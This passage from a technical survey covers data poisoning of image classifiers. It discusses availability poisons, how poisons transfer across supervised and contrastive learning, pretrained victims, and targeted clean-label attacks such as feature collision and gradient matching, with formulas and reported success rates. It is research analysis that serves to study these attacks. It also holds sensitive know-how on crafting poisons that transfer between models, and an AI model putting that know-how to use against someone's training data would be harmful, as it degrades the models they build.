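Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim than Yu and colleagues. They think availability poisons work by making a deep network behave more like a linear model, which would make it less able to learn complex features.

They measure this with the fast gradient sign method, an evasion attack that takes a single step based on the input gradient at the original image. The attack should work best on a model whose gradient changes little along that step, so they treat a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of linearity. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on half clean and half PIL images fell from 89.73% to 45.33% at a bound of 1/255, while the accuracy of one trained on the clean half alone fell from 87.69% to 59.69%. The fall was 16.4 percentage points larger with the PIL images, and seven other poisons increased it by 10 to 25 points.

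The measurement doesn't isolate linearity. To first order, the damage from this attack is the bound times the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient, so a model can be more vulnerable just because its gradient is larger. A network that relies on a pattern of size 8/255 must be sensitive to changes of about that size. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues also found that PIL training raised the network's sensitivity to its input in almost every direction. Autoregressive noise, the one poison here known not to be linearly separable, produced one of the largest extra falls (25.15 points).

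The experiments also use partly poisoned networks, because a fully poisoned one has almost no accuracy to lose. This limits the test, since partly poisoned networks still classify most clean images correctly, and a change detected in them is a change in networks that the poison has largely failed to harm. The result supports the view that victims learn the shortcut, but it does not yet support the view that linearization causes their loss of accuracy.

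### Useful features underneath the shortcut

A victim with 10% accuracy may still have learned useful features from the images. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) froze all of a poisoned ResNet-18 except its last layer, then retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. The retrained layer can use any useful features in the frozen layers. The table gives the best accuracy from any point in training.

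| Frozen layers trained on | Accuracy with a new last layer, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97 |
| Adversarial examples | 69.99 |
| Fixed random noise for each class | 66.79 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 43.31 |
| Error-minimizing noise, one pattern per class | 34.09 |

Most victims had learned useful features, but those trained on data with error-minimizing noise, which lowers a surrogate's training loss, had learned almost none. The protection may still have practical value despite these figures. In the 2022 paper, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 81.01% accuracy, so anyone with that many clean images would do better to ignore the poisoned ones.

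The frozen features kept improving throughout training on adversarial examples, as one would expect if the perturbations contain real features of other classes. When the poison was autoregressive noise or fixed random noise, useful features appeared in the first epochs (passes through the data) and then deteriorated. The shortcut seems to displace visible content that the network had begun to learn.

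A victim model that starts with good features should then be harder to mislead, and the results in *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) support this. Li and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 54.20% with Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, compared with 84.10% on clean data. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, error-minimizing noise gradually became effective at protecting the data again.

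Their own poison reduces the pretrained network to 14.40% accuracy. They optimize a perturbation for each class so that it overrides the content of pictures from *other* classes on a pretrained surrogate. This is much closer to evasion, since the perturbation has to outweigh features that the model already has. Attackers have the most freedom to invent a feature when the victim starts from random weights.

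### Why partly poisoned data do so little harm

Demontis and colleagues found that neural networks resisted most poisons built on simple surrogates, which seems to conflict with PIL's results. But their attacker supplied at most a fifth of the training digits, while PIL alters every training image. When PIL altered only 10% of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still reached 92.33% accuracy. With the same linear surrogate and victim, the poison can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on how much of the training data is altered. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that such attacks usually need to alter the whole training set.

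Liu and colleagues explain this with the parameter gradients of the two kinds of image. Let $L_c$ and $L_u$ be the average losses on clean and poisoned images, and α the poisoned share. A small training step with learning rate η changes the clean loss by

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\Big[(1-\alpha)\lVert\nabla_w L_c\rVert^2+\alpha\,\nabla_w L_u^\top\nabla_w L_c\Big].$$

The first term is progress from the clean images, and the second is the side effect of learning from the poisoned ones. If the two parameter gradients are at right angles, the second term is zero, and the network learns from its clean images as it would without the poison, but at $1-\alpha$ times the speed.

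This makes the two results compatible. A deep network has enough parameters to learn the shortcut from the poisoned images and visible content from the clean ones, and it uses the visible content to classify clean test images. The attacks on small linear classifiers relied on poisoned digits interfering with the clean ones. PIL doesn't need this interference. It works by leaving the victim nothing but the shortcut to learn, so it fails when clean images provide an alternative.

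The evidence that the gradients are at right angles is mixed. Liu and colleagues assume that they are throughout training, but in their measurements the cosine between clean and PIL parameter gradients began at 0.63 and came close to zero only after three epochs. For autoregressive noise, it stayed above 0.97 for four epochs, which may just mean that the network did not yet distinguish clean images from poisoned ones. The team took these measurements on networks trained entirely on poisoned images, not on the mixtures that the theorem describes.

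Even a small departure from a right angle between the gradients from clean and poisoned images can matter when clean data are scarce. By the tenth epoch, the cosine between them for PIL was −0.08. If the two gradients were equally long, this would slow progress on the clean images by about 8% with half the data poisoned and about 72% with 90% poisoned. The real effect is probably smaller, because the gradient from poisoned images should shrink once the network has fitted them. The evidence from measured accuracies is mixed.

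| Poison | Clean share of training data | Clean images alone, % | With the poisoned images added, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL | 10% | 68.78 | 74.81 |
| Synthetic noise | 10% | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Autoregressive noise | 10% | 81.01 | 76.13 |
| Autoregressive noise | 5% | 74.97 | 62.69 |

Different groups trained these networks in different ways, so only comparisons within a row are safe. PIL and synthetic noise helped a little, and autoregressive noise hurt. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a much larger drop in accuracy, from 91.16% to 69.68%, after adding its poisoned images to a clean half of the data. So "neither help nor hinder" is roughly true of PIL, but not of availability poisons in general.

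As in Fowl and colleagues' face experiment, clean images of other classes don't help the network recognize the poisoned class. When Yu and colleagues added synthetic noise to a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 94.7%. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) finds the same asymmetry with another poison. The network assigns clean images of a poisoned class to other classes, but rarely assigns clean images of other classes to the poisoned one.

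Even when every picture of a class is poisoned, a network does not always learn the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues poisoned one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100. With autoregressive noise, accuracy on that class was 90%, compared with 88% without poison. They suspect that 1% of the training data is too little for some poisons to work.

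## The same poisoned images under a different learning algorithm

Every victim so far has learned by predicting the label of each training image, which is called *supervised learning*. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) kept the poisoned images and the ResNet-18 architecture fixed and changed only the learning algorithm. Poisons that reduced one victim's accuracy to near chance had almost no effect on another victim trained with a different algorithm.

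### Learning with and without labels

*Self-supervised contrastive learning* first trains a network without labels. It makes two random variants, or *views*, of each image by cropping it, changing its colours and sometimes removing colour. The network learns to give two views of one image similar feature vectors and views of different images dissimilar ones. The victim then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its features with labels, which is called *linear probing*. SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam are algorithms of this kind. MoCo and BYOL also use a *momentum encoder*, a second copy of the network whose weights are a slow running average of the first copy's.

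*Supervised contrastive learning* uses similar views but also uses labels from the start, and pulls together the features of all images in a class.

Two quantities describe most of what contrastive training tries to achieve. If $g(x)$ is the feature vector of an image, scaled to length one, and $\pi$ and $\tau$ are random transformations, they are

$$\mathcal A=\mathbb E\,\lVert g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal U=\log\mathbb E\,e^{-2\lVert g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(z))\rVert^2},$$

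where $x$ and $z$ are separate draws from the data. The first, *alignment*, is low when two views of one image get nearly the same features. The second, *uniformity*, is low when the features of different images are spread out.

### One set of images, six ways to learn

Liu, Backes and Zhang compared three kinds of poison on CIFAR-10, with every training image altered by at most 8/255. The attacker makes *error-minimizing* poisons by alternately training a surrogate and altering the images, each time to lower the surrogate's training loss. *Contrastive* poisons are made the same way, but with the loss of a contrastive algorithm. The *adversarial* poisons are the class-targeted ones from Fowl and colleagues. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images.

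| Poison | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59 | 94.75 | 91.18 | 92.00 | 91.43 | 90.59 |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47 | 89.04 | 88.81 | 89.31 | 89.34 | 88.90 |
| Adversarial | 6.94 | 60.62 | 75.33 | 76.66 | 75.96 | 75.17 |
| Contrastive, made for SimCLR | 93.80 | 94.21 | 38.70 | 87.34 | 78.68 | 39.06 |
| Contrastive, made for BYOL | 93.72 | 94.07 | 47.17 | 53.79 | 38.41 | 33.01 |

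Error-minimizing poisons ruin supervised learning, but models trained on them with any contrastive method still reach about 89% accuracy. Adversarial poisons keep some of their effect under contrastive learning. Poisons made for SimCLR do not harm supervised models and barely harm BYOL, which is self-supervised like SimCLR.

Changing the architecture matters much less than changing the learning algorithm. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022), which introduced contrastive poisons, made them with SimCLR on a ResNet-18 and tested them on five architectures, all trained with SimCLR. Accuracy ranged from 35.1% to 49.1%. Surrogate capacity cannot explain the differences within any row of the table, because each row uses a single surrogate.

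### A shortcut for matching views

He et al. found that contrastive poisons provide a shortcut for matching views rather than for predicting labels. The trained network gave two views of a poisoned image almost identical features, with a cosine distance close to zero. For clean images, the distance could be as large as one. The network had learned to match views by their shared perturbation rather than their content.

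When each image has its own perturbation, these perturbations are not linearly separable by class, which fits their failure against supervised models. He and colleagues also made a version with one perturbation per class, which reduced supervised accuracy to about 10%. It was less effective against SimCLR, which kept 68.0% accuracy, compared with 44.9% under the image-by-image version. One pattern can therefore be a shortcut for both tasks if the attacker ties it to the labels.

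The momentum encoder seems to explain much of BYOL's resistance. A poison for BYOL has to make the two views match after they pass through two different copies of the network, whereas SimCLR has only one copy. He et al. tested this by computing the perturbations for MoCo in two ways. Poisons made with gradients through the main network alone left BYOL at 87.2% accuracy, and taking gradients through both copies reduced that to 71.1%.

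Contrastive poisons also lose less of their effect than most poisons for supervised learning when some of the training data is clean. When He and colleagues left a tenth of CIFAR-10 clean, SimCLR reached 70.6% accuracy after training on the clean images alone and 59.1% after training on the clean and poisoned images together.

### The role of data augmentation

Error-minimizing poisons fail against contrastive learning, even the supervised version, which uses labels. A shortcut to the labels is useless to an algorithm that trains without them, but this cannot be the whole explanation for the failure.

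A better explanation is *augmentation*, the random transformation of training images. Supervised training normally uses only small crops and flips, whereas contrastive training also distorts colour. When Liu, Backes and Zhang converted the images to grayscale before ordinary supervised training, accuracy rose from 18.47% to 91.09% on error-minimizing poisons, but only from 6.94% to 9.97% on adversarial poisons. Evidently, only the error-minimizing shortcut depends on colour. Contrastive learning removes colour from only some views, but matching a grey view with a coloured one should favour features that do not depend on colour.

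Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, used this to build an attack. They kept the supervised loss but applied contrastive-style augmentation while making the poisons. This reduced SimCLR's accuracy on error-minimizing poisons from 89.0% to 52.4%, while a supervised victim still reached only 18.9%. SimCLR's accuracy was 58.7% when they strengthened only the grayscale transformation and 88.7% when they strengthened only the cropping.

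A poison can affect a model trained with contrastive learning even if the attacker never computes a contrastive loss. Wang, Zhu and Gao suggest that this is because strong augmentation makes supervised training resemble contrastive training. When they trained a classifier on strongly augmented images, the contrastive loss fell along with the supervised loss.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhu and Gao report 13.6% accuracy for SimCLR on these poisons. Liu, Backes and Zhang tested the same method and got 61.11%, only 2.41 points below the 63.52% for clean data.

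### Damaged features or a misled last layer

Estimates of how well adversarial poisons work against SimCLR also vary. The poisoned model's accuracy was 48.4% in Wang, Zhu and Gao's test, 75.33% in Liu, Backes and Zhang's, and 81.5% in He and colleagues'. Part of the reason is that He and colleagues trained the linear probe on clean images. Wang, Zhu and Gao tried both clean and poisoned images, and found that training the probe on clean images recovers much of the accuracy lost to adversarial poisons but little of the accuracy lost to contrastive ones.

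Contrastive poisons therefore damage the features themselves. With adversarial poisons, the network still learns useful features, but it maps poisoned and clean images to different regions of feature space, so a linear layer trained on the poisoned images misclassifies the clean ones. That layer is the only part of the victim trained with labels, so some of the apparent transfer to contrastive learning may be an attack on supervised learning.

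Wang, Zhu and Gao measured how much alignment and uniformity differed between clean and poisoned images in SimCLR networks trained on 16 kinds of poison. Larger differences went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88. An error-minimizing poison changed both quantities very little, which suggests that the features SimCLR learned were mostly insensitive to it.

The three studies' estimates disagree, but in all of them adversarial poisons harmed SimCLR more than error-minimizing ones did. In Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests, SimCLR still reached 90.6% accuracy with synthetic noise and 88.8% with autoregressive noise, neither of which contains features of natural images. Both kinds of noise were as harmful as adversarial perturbations under supervised learning, so these results give some support to the feature account, because the perturbations that contain natural-image features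 carry over better to a different way of learning.

### A poison for several kinds of victim

An attacker usually cannot know which algorithm the victim will use, and the victim can try several and keep the best. Liu, Backes and Zhang therefore judge a poison by its worst case for the attacker, which is the highest accuracy that any of the six algorithms achieves.

Their remedy is an attack that alternates between contrastive and supervised learning. The surrogate is a single network with two interchangeable last layers, one for each kind of learning. The attack first trains the surrogate to lower a contrastive loss that combines alignment and uniformity, then adjusts the perturbations to lower the same loss. It then repeats both steps with the supervised loss. The full cycle runs for 300 epochs.

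On CIFAR-10, the resulting poison has a worst-case victim accuracy of 41.72%, under supervised contrastive learning, compared with 48.61% for the best earlier method. It works against a broader range of learning algorithms but is weaker against supervised learning, where victims reach 37.34%, far more than with adversarial poisons. The poison does much better on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its worst case there is 4.57%, compared with 63.07% on clean data.

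The two kinds of learning had to share a surrogate network. With separate surrogates, the worst case rose to 84.11%. Adding together two finished poisons, each with half the perturbation bound, gave 92.12%. Liu, Backes and Zhang think that a perturbation made for one learner acts like random noise on an unrelated one, and that a shared network leads the search to patterns that affect both. Changing the victim's architecture had little effect, and the worst case stayed below 45% on four other networks.

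### Non-robust features under other objectives

If non-robust features belong to the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, other kinds of learning algorithm should be able to use them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with images built to contain only such features. For each photograph $x$, they altered a different photograph slightly until a standard supervised network computed nearly the same features for both, then gave the altered photograph the label of $x$. They also made a *robust* version of the dataset, using an adversarially trained network and no limit on the alteration.

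They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: a supervised classifier, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder (which fills in hidden patches of an image) and a diffusion model (which removes noise from images). They then trained a linear probe on each model using the same dataset and tested it on natural images. To compare methods of different strength, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on natural images, and called the ratio *relative usefulness*.

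On CIFAR-10, the relative usefulness of non-robust features was 0.433 for SimCLR and 0.307 for the lowest-scoring of the four methods. The lowest score for robust features was 0.791. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.141 with the diffusion model. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one *paradigm*, their word for a kind of learning such as supervised or contrastive.

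The test is harder on self-supervised methods than it looks, because the labels match only the faint perturbations, while the visible content comes from unrelated photographs. A self-supervised network may learn good features from that content and still fail at linear probing, since the content doesn't predict the labels. A low score shows that the network discarded the perturbations, but not that they contain nothing useful.

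An experiment in the appendix avoids this problem by starting from random noise, which has no visible content to compete with. Li, Wang and colleagues altered the noise until a contrastive network gave it the features of real images. A new contrastive network trained on the results reached 60.02% accuracy on natural test images, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%. The supervised network could use any pattern that predicted the labels, and the patterns it learned were of little use on real photographs.

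Adversarial examples followed the same division. They transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network trained with labels, and poorly between models from different paradigms, even when they shared an architecture. But the division is not absolute. With perturbations bounded by 4/255, an attack on SimCLR's full training loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. The attack reduced it to 59.76% when it left out the augmentation and an extra layer that SimCLR uses in training. An attack that pushed an image's features away from their original values reduced it to 33.20%, and a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%.

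### Does the feature account survive?

These results could mean that the feature account fails. If a competent model trained on the same photographs does not learn the fragile patterns, their presence in the data cannot fully explain transfer.

The other reading is that "shared" should mean shared by models with the same training objective. This stays close to the original definition, which calls a feature useful if it correlates with the *label* and so gives no reason to expect a network trained without labels to use it. The restricted account also correctly predicts that adversarial poisons, like adversarial examples, transfer widely among supervised architectures but lose much of their effect on victim models that learn in another way.

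The second reading seems better, but "the same objective" is too narrow a condition. Transfer depends on which patterns the whole training procedure favors, including the augmentation and any second copy of the network. SimSiam is essentially BYOL without the momentum encoder, and their losses are nearly identical, yet poisons made for SimCLR leave SimSiam at 39.06% accuracy and BYOL at 87.34%. Grayscale conversion disables error-minimizing poisons without changing the objective.

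We can sometimes identify those patterns in advance. For example, a colour shortcut should fail when training removes colour, and a perturbation without class structure should not give a supervised victim model a shortcut to the labels.

### What input gradients leave out

In the earlier least-squares example, two models with identical input gradients responded differently to a poison because they were trained on different data. Models trained with different learning algorithms can also respond differently despite having identical input gradients, because an input gradient depends on the algorithm only through the final parameters.

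Suppose that two linear learners both have weights $w$, and that an attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to a training image $x$ with label $y$. For a supervised learner with squared loss, the parameter gradient is

$$\nabla_w\,\tfrac12\big(w^\top(x+\delta)-y\big)^2=\big(w^\top(x+\delta)-y\big)(x+\delta).$$

The other learner tries only to give two views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the same output. If the augmentation leaves the pattern unchanged, both views contain it, and the parameter gradient is

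$$\nabla_w\,\tfrac12\big(w^\top(x_1+\delta)-w^\top(x_2+\delta)\big)^2=\big(w^\top(x_1-x_2)\big)(x_1-x_2).$$

The pattern cancels out of the contrastive learner's update but changes the supervised learner's, even though the two models are identical. In a real contrastive algorithm, the pattern cancels only partly, because the network is not linear and the loss usually also compares different images.

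In the table, the error-minimizing and adversarial poisons both come from supervised ResNet-18 surrogates and are tested on the same SimCLR victim, yet one leaves 88.81% accuracy and the other 75.33%. The cosine between a clean supervised model and a clean SimCLR model is the same for both poisons, so it cannot explain this difference.

The poisoning gradient includes the learning algorithm because it passes through the training updates. The success of a shared surrogate is consistent with a gradient account based on the poisoning gradient, because the attack searches for perturbations that lower both losses on one network. But Liu, Backes and Zhang did not measure the cosine between their victims' poisoning gradients, so this account remains untested here.

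### Victims with pretrained weights

Most people who train an image classifier today start from a network already trained on a large dataset. Two studies from 2026 tested poisons on classifiers trained this way, and in both the poisons lost much of their effect.

Li, Xu and colleagues found that pretrained victims resisted error-minimizing poisons as well as synthetic noise. A ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing poisons reached 16.42% accuracy from scratch and 61.82% when pretrained on ImageNet. A poison designed to transfer between learning algorithms was even less effective against pretrained victims. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds class structure to contrastive poisons so that they also work on supervised victims. Li, Xu and colleagues measured 10.67% accuracy with this poison from scratch but 82.72% with pretraining, close to the 84.10% for clean data. Making the poison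 with a pretrained surrogate did not help (82.65%). A poison that transfers between learning algorithms may therefore fail when the victim starts from different weights.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, also froze some of the pretrained layers. When they froze the first two of a ResNet-18's four blocks, accuracy after training on error-minimizing poisons was 64.93%, compared with 18.47% for a network trained from scratch. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79.27%, compared with 13.91% from scratch. Freezing the last two blocks instead gave 12.41% with autoregressive noise, so the early layers provide the protection.

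Their explanation uses the input gradient again. If $\Phi(x)$ is the output of the frozen layers, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes it by about $\nabla_x\Phi(x)\,\delta$. These layers cannot adapt to the poison, so it affects them just as a test-time perturbation would. Wang, Ni and colleagues argue that the product is small because pretrained early layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, while the poisons consist mostly of finer patterns. They infer this mismatch partly from the frequency content of the images and perturbations, and a direct measurement would be more convincing. Still, the original gradient account should apply to this part of the poisoned network, because it does not change during training.

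Attackers can adapt to pretrained victims, though with mixed results. Wang, Ni and colleagues built poisons against one set of ImageNet weights. These held a victim with the same weights to 28% accuracy, but victims with other pretrained weights reached 45% or more. The method of Li, Xu and colleagues did better across different pretrained weights, reducing victims pretrained on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and SVHN to 14.40%, 20.58% and 9.75%, respectively. These victims could update all their layers, so the two results are not directly comparable. Li, Xu and colleagues also list no self-supervised network among their pretrained victims, so it is unclear whether their poison would work on one.

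## Poisons aimed at a single test image

Freezing a victim's early layers can protect it from availability poisons but also makes targeted attacks easier. The attacker cannot alter the chosen test image, called the *target image*, but if most of the victim's layers never change, the attacker can work out in advance how the victim will represent that image and every poison.

Nearly all the poisons below are *clean-label*, meaning that the attacker slightly alters a few training images but keeps their correct labels. An attack succeeds only if the victim model assigns the target image to the class the attacker chose.

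### Feature collision and frozen extractors

Suppose that the target image $x_t$ shows an aeroplane and the attacker wants the victim to call it a frog. The victim's owner takes a pretrained network, freezes everything below the last layer, and trains a new last layer. The frozen part is a *feature extractor*, with output $\phi(x)$. In *feature collision*, the attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a frog, $x_b$, and searches for

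$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2 .$$

The poisoned image still looks like a frog and is correctly labelled "frog", but its features are nearly the same as the aeroplane's. A last layer trained to classify it as a frog will probably classify the aeroplane as a frog too.

This is close to an evasion attack. The search follows a derivative with respect to the pixels, with the parameters fixed, and it differs mainly in aiming at a point in feature space rather than at a class. The victim's training is also easy to predict. If the last layer has weights $W$ and gives an image the class probabilities $q(x)$, its parameter gradient on an image labelled "frog" is

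$$\nabla_W\ell=\big(q(x)-e_{\text{frog}}\big)\,\phi(x)^\top ,$$

where $e_{\text{frog}}$ has a one for "frog" and zeros elsewhere. The pixels matter only through $\phi(x)$. If the poison and the aeroplane have the same features, they have the same parameter gradient for every possible $W$, so training on the poison is equivalent to training on the aeroplane with the wrong label.

If the victim uses a different frozen extractor, the poison works only if the two images also have similar features in that extractor. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). They pretrained extractors on CIFAR-100, then trained last layers on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 that the attacker had altered by at most 8/255. They ran a similar test on TinyImageNet. They tried feature collision and two attacks that use the poisons as a group. *Convex polytope*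 makes the target image's features a weighted average of the poisons' features, and *bullseye polytope* tries to put those features at the centre of the region spanned by the poisons. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, surrogate's extractor | CIFAR-10, other extractors | TinyImageNet, surrogate's extractor | TinyImageNet, other extractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
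| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |

The strongest attack succeeds only about a tenth as often when the extractor changes. The evasion attacks of Zhang and colleagues transferred much better at the same bound, but they only had to cause some mistake, while a collision has to reproduce the features of one particular image. Two networks can share enough features to make the same mistake even if only one of them represents the poison and target images as nearly identical.

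Poisons transfer much better when the attacker builds them against several architectures at once. With 250 altered images, feature collision succeeded on other extractors 17% of the time using one surrogate and 69% using several. But 250 is a large number of poisons, equal to the number of training images in each class.

### What training from scratch removes

When the victim trains every layer from random weights, $\phi$ changes throughout training. Only identical images are guaranteed to have identical features in every network, so two different images that collide in the surrogate's feature space may be far apart in the victim's. Their parameter gradients then no longer match.

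Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found that feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch, whatever the poison budget. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, compared it with their own attack, *gradient matching*, using the same search procedure for each. They altered 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained the victims from scratch, with these success rates in percent:

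| Victim | Perturbation bound | Gradient matching | Bullseye polytope | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 32/255 | 86.25 | 78.75 | 52.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 90.00 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

Collisions fail almost completely on the ResNet-18 but not on the smaller network, where the attacker could also make larger changes. Depth is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a collision attack often worked on VGG16, another deep network. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' TinyImageNet test, bullseye polytope succeeded against 44% of VGG16 networks trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching. With only 25 trials per attack, that difference could be chance. Some architectures may learn similar enough features on every run that a collision still works after retraining, but neither team tested this.

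### Matching the gradient of a wrong label

An attacker without constraints could add the aeroplane to the training set with the label "frog". Gradient matching instead tries to reproduce the effect that this mislabelled image would have on training. Let $g_t$ be the parameter gradient of the loss on the target image with the wrong label, and let $g_p$ be the sum of the parameter gradients from the poisons with their correct labels:

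$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\delta_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data, freezes its parameters $\theta$, and chooses perturbations within the bound to minimize

$$\mathcal B(\delta,\theta)=1-\frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}.$$

The search takes 250 steps from random starting perturbations. Geiping and colleagues run it eight times and keep the poisons with the highest cosine.

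Gradient matching also relies on gradient alignment, but of a different kind from the one that explains evasion transfer. To explain evasion transfer, researchers measure the cosine between two models' input gradients on the same image. In gradient matching, the attacker directly maximizes the cosine between parameter gradients for different images within one model. A high value shows that the poisons' gradient points in a similar direction to the mislabelled image's gradient on the surrogate, but not that it will on another network.

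The cosine between the parameter gradients of a ResNet and a VGG is undefined, because the two networks have different numbers of parameters. To explain transfer through gradients, we therefore need to know whether the cosine between $g_t$ and $g_p$ is also high in the victim when it is high in the surrogate. For a single training step with learning rate α, the poisoning gradient is $-\alpha M g_t$, which is the earlier formula for convergence with α in place of the inverse Hessian.

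The cosine matters because of a standard bound on gradient descent. Let $g$ be the parameter gradient of the victim's whole training loss, γ its angle to $g_t$, and Λ a limit on how fast $g_t$ can change as the parameters move. After one step, the loss on the mislabelled target image satisfies

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\lVert g\rVert\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\gamma+\frac{\alpha^2\Lambda}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

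So if the cosine is positive and the step size satisfies $\alpha<2\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\gamma/(\Lambda\lVert g\rVert)$, ordinary training moves the victim toward the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues state a similar condition with the ratio of gradient lengths inverted, but their proof has the ratio as written here. They also prove that if the cosine eventually stays above some positive number, $g_t$ shrinks to zero. Training could still stall at a point where the victim labels the aeroplane correctly, so the theorem does not guarantee that the attack succeeds.

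The theorem requires $g_t$ to align with the gradient from *all* the training data, but the attacker aligns it only with the gradient from the poisons, often 1% of the images, and only at one set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment during training. The cosine between $g_t$ and the training gradient stayed positive throughout in a poisoned ResNet-18, whereas in a clean one it was positive early on and then turned negative. This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a ResNet-18. Measuring the same cosine in victim models that resist the poison would show whether the mechanism also explains transfer.

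Poisons fitted to one surrogate can also fail when only the victim's training procedure differs. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded every time when the victim trained without random crops or flips. Success fell to 32.5% when the victim used these transformations, but recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same kind while making the poisons.

### Transfer among architectures

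Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to make poisons, altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8/255. They then tested the poisons on three architectures trained from scratch. Each success rate is a percentage of 100 combinations of target image and poisons.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
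| Two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |

The poisons transfer well to MobileNet-V2 and poorly to VGG11. Adding more ResNet-18s to the surrogates doesn't help with VGG11, but adding VGG11s does. The last row shows that one set of poisons can work on all three architectures, and that VGG11 is not immune to poisons of this size. It is not evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar architecture, because the attacker used all three as surrogates.

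Gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet, while altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255. Geiping and colleagues tried it on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains image classifiers without revealing how. For one target image and a bound of 32/255, the attacker's class was among the top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

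*MetaPoison* reports more encouraging results on transfer. Its attack trains a surrogate for two steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, then differentiates the loss on the mislabelled target image through those two steps, which is much easier than differentiating through a whole training run. It averages the resulting gradients over 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch, and restarts each one from new random weights when its training ends. When Huang and colleagues used a single surrogate, the poisons fitted its current parameters and had no useful effect on new networks.

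This resembles the variance argument for simple surrogates in evasion, but for a poison the surrogates also have to differ in how far along they are in training.

Huang and colleagues tested transfer among a small convolutional network with batch normalization (a step that rescales each layer's outputs during training), a VGG13 without it, and a ResNet20. Poisons made with ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two architectures. Poisons made with VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20 than poisons made with ResNet20 did on VGG13.

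A cosine alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because the angle between two vectors is the same in either direction. In the linear formula, the effect of moving a poison a distance $r$ along the surrogate's poisoning gradient is

$$\text{ResNet20}\to\text{VGG13}:\ r\lVert G_{\text{VGG}}\rVert\cos\theta,\qquad
\text{VGG13}\to\text{ResNet20}:\ r\lVert G_{\text{Res}}\rVert\cos\theta .$$

The two effects can differ if one victim has a larger poisoning gradient. Gradient size would explain the result only if VGG13 were much easier to poison than ResNet20. But ResNet20 was not especially resistant. Poisons made with ResNet20 itself succeeded 72% of the time when the attacker altered 1% of the images to get a bird classified as a dog. Huang and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so size may still contribute.

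They suggest that batch normalization in the surrogate may regularize the search for poisons, and VGG13 has no batch normalization. In the linear formula, only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, so this explanation depends on the search taking many steps, over which it can reach a better or worse set of poisons. The account of Demontis and colleagues does not imply symmetry either, since it combines the victim's vulnerability with the surrogate's complexity.

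The capacity account would predict an asymmetry in this direction, because a standard ResNet20 has far fewer parameters than a standard VGG13. But the architectures also differ in normalization and in how their layers connect, so the comparison cannot show that capacity is the cause.

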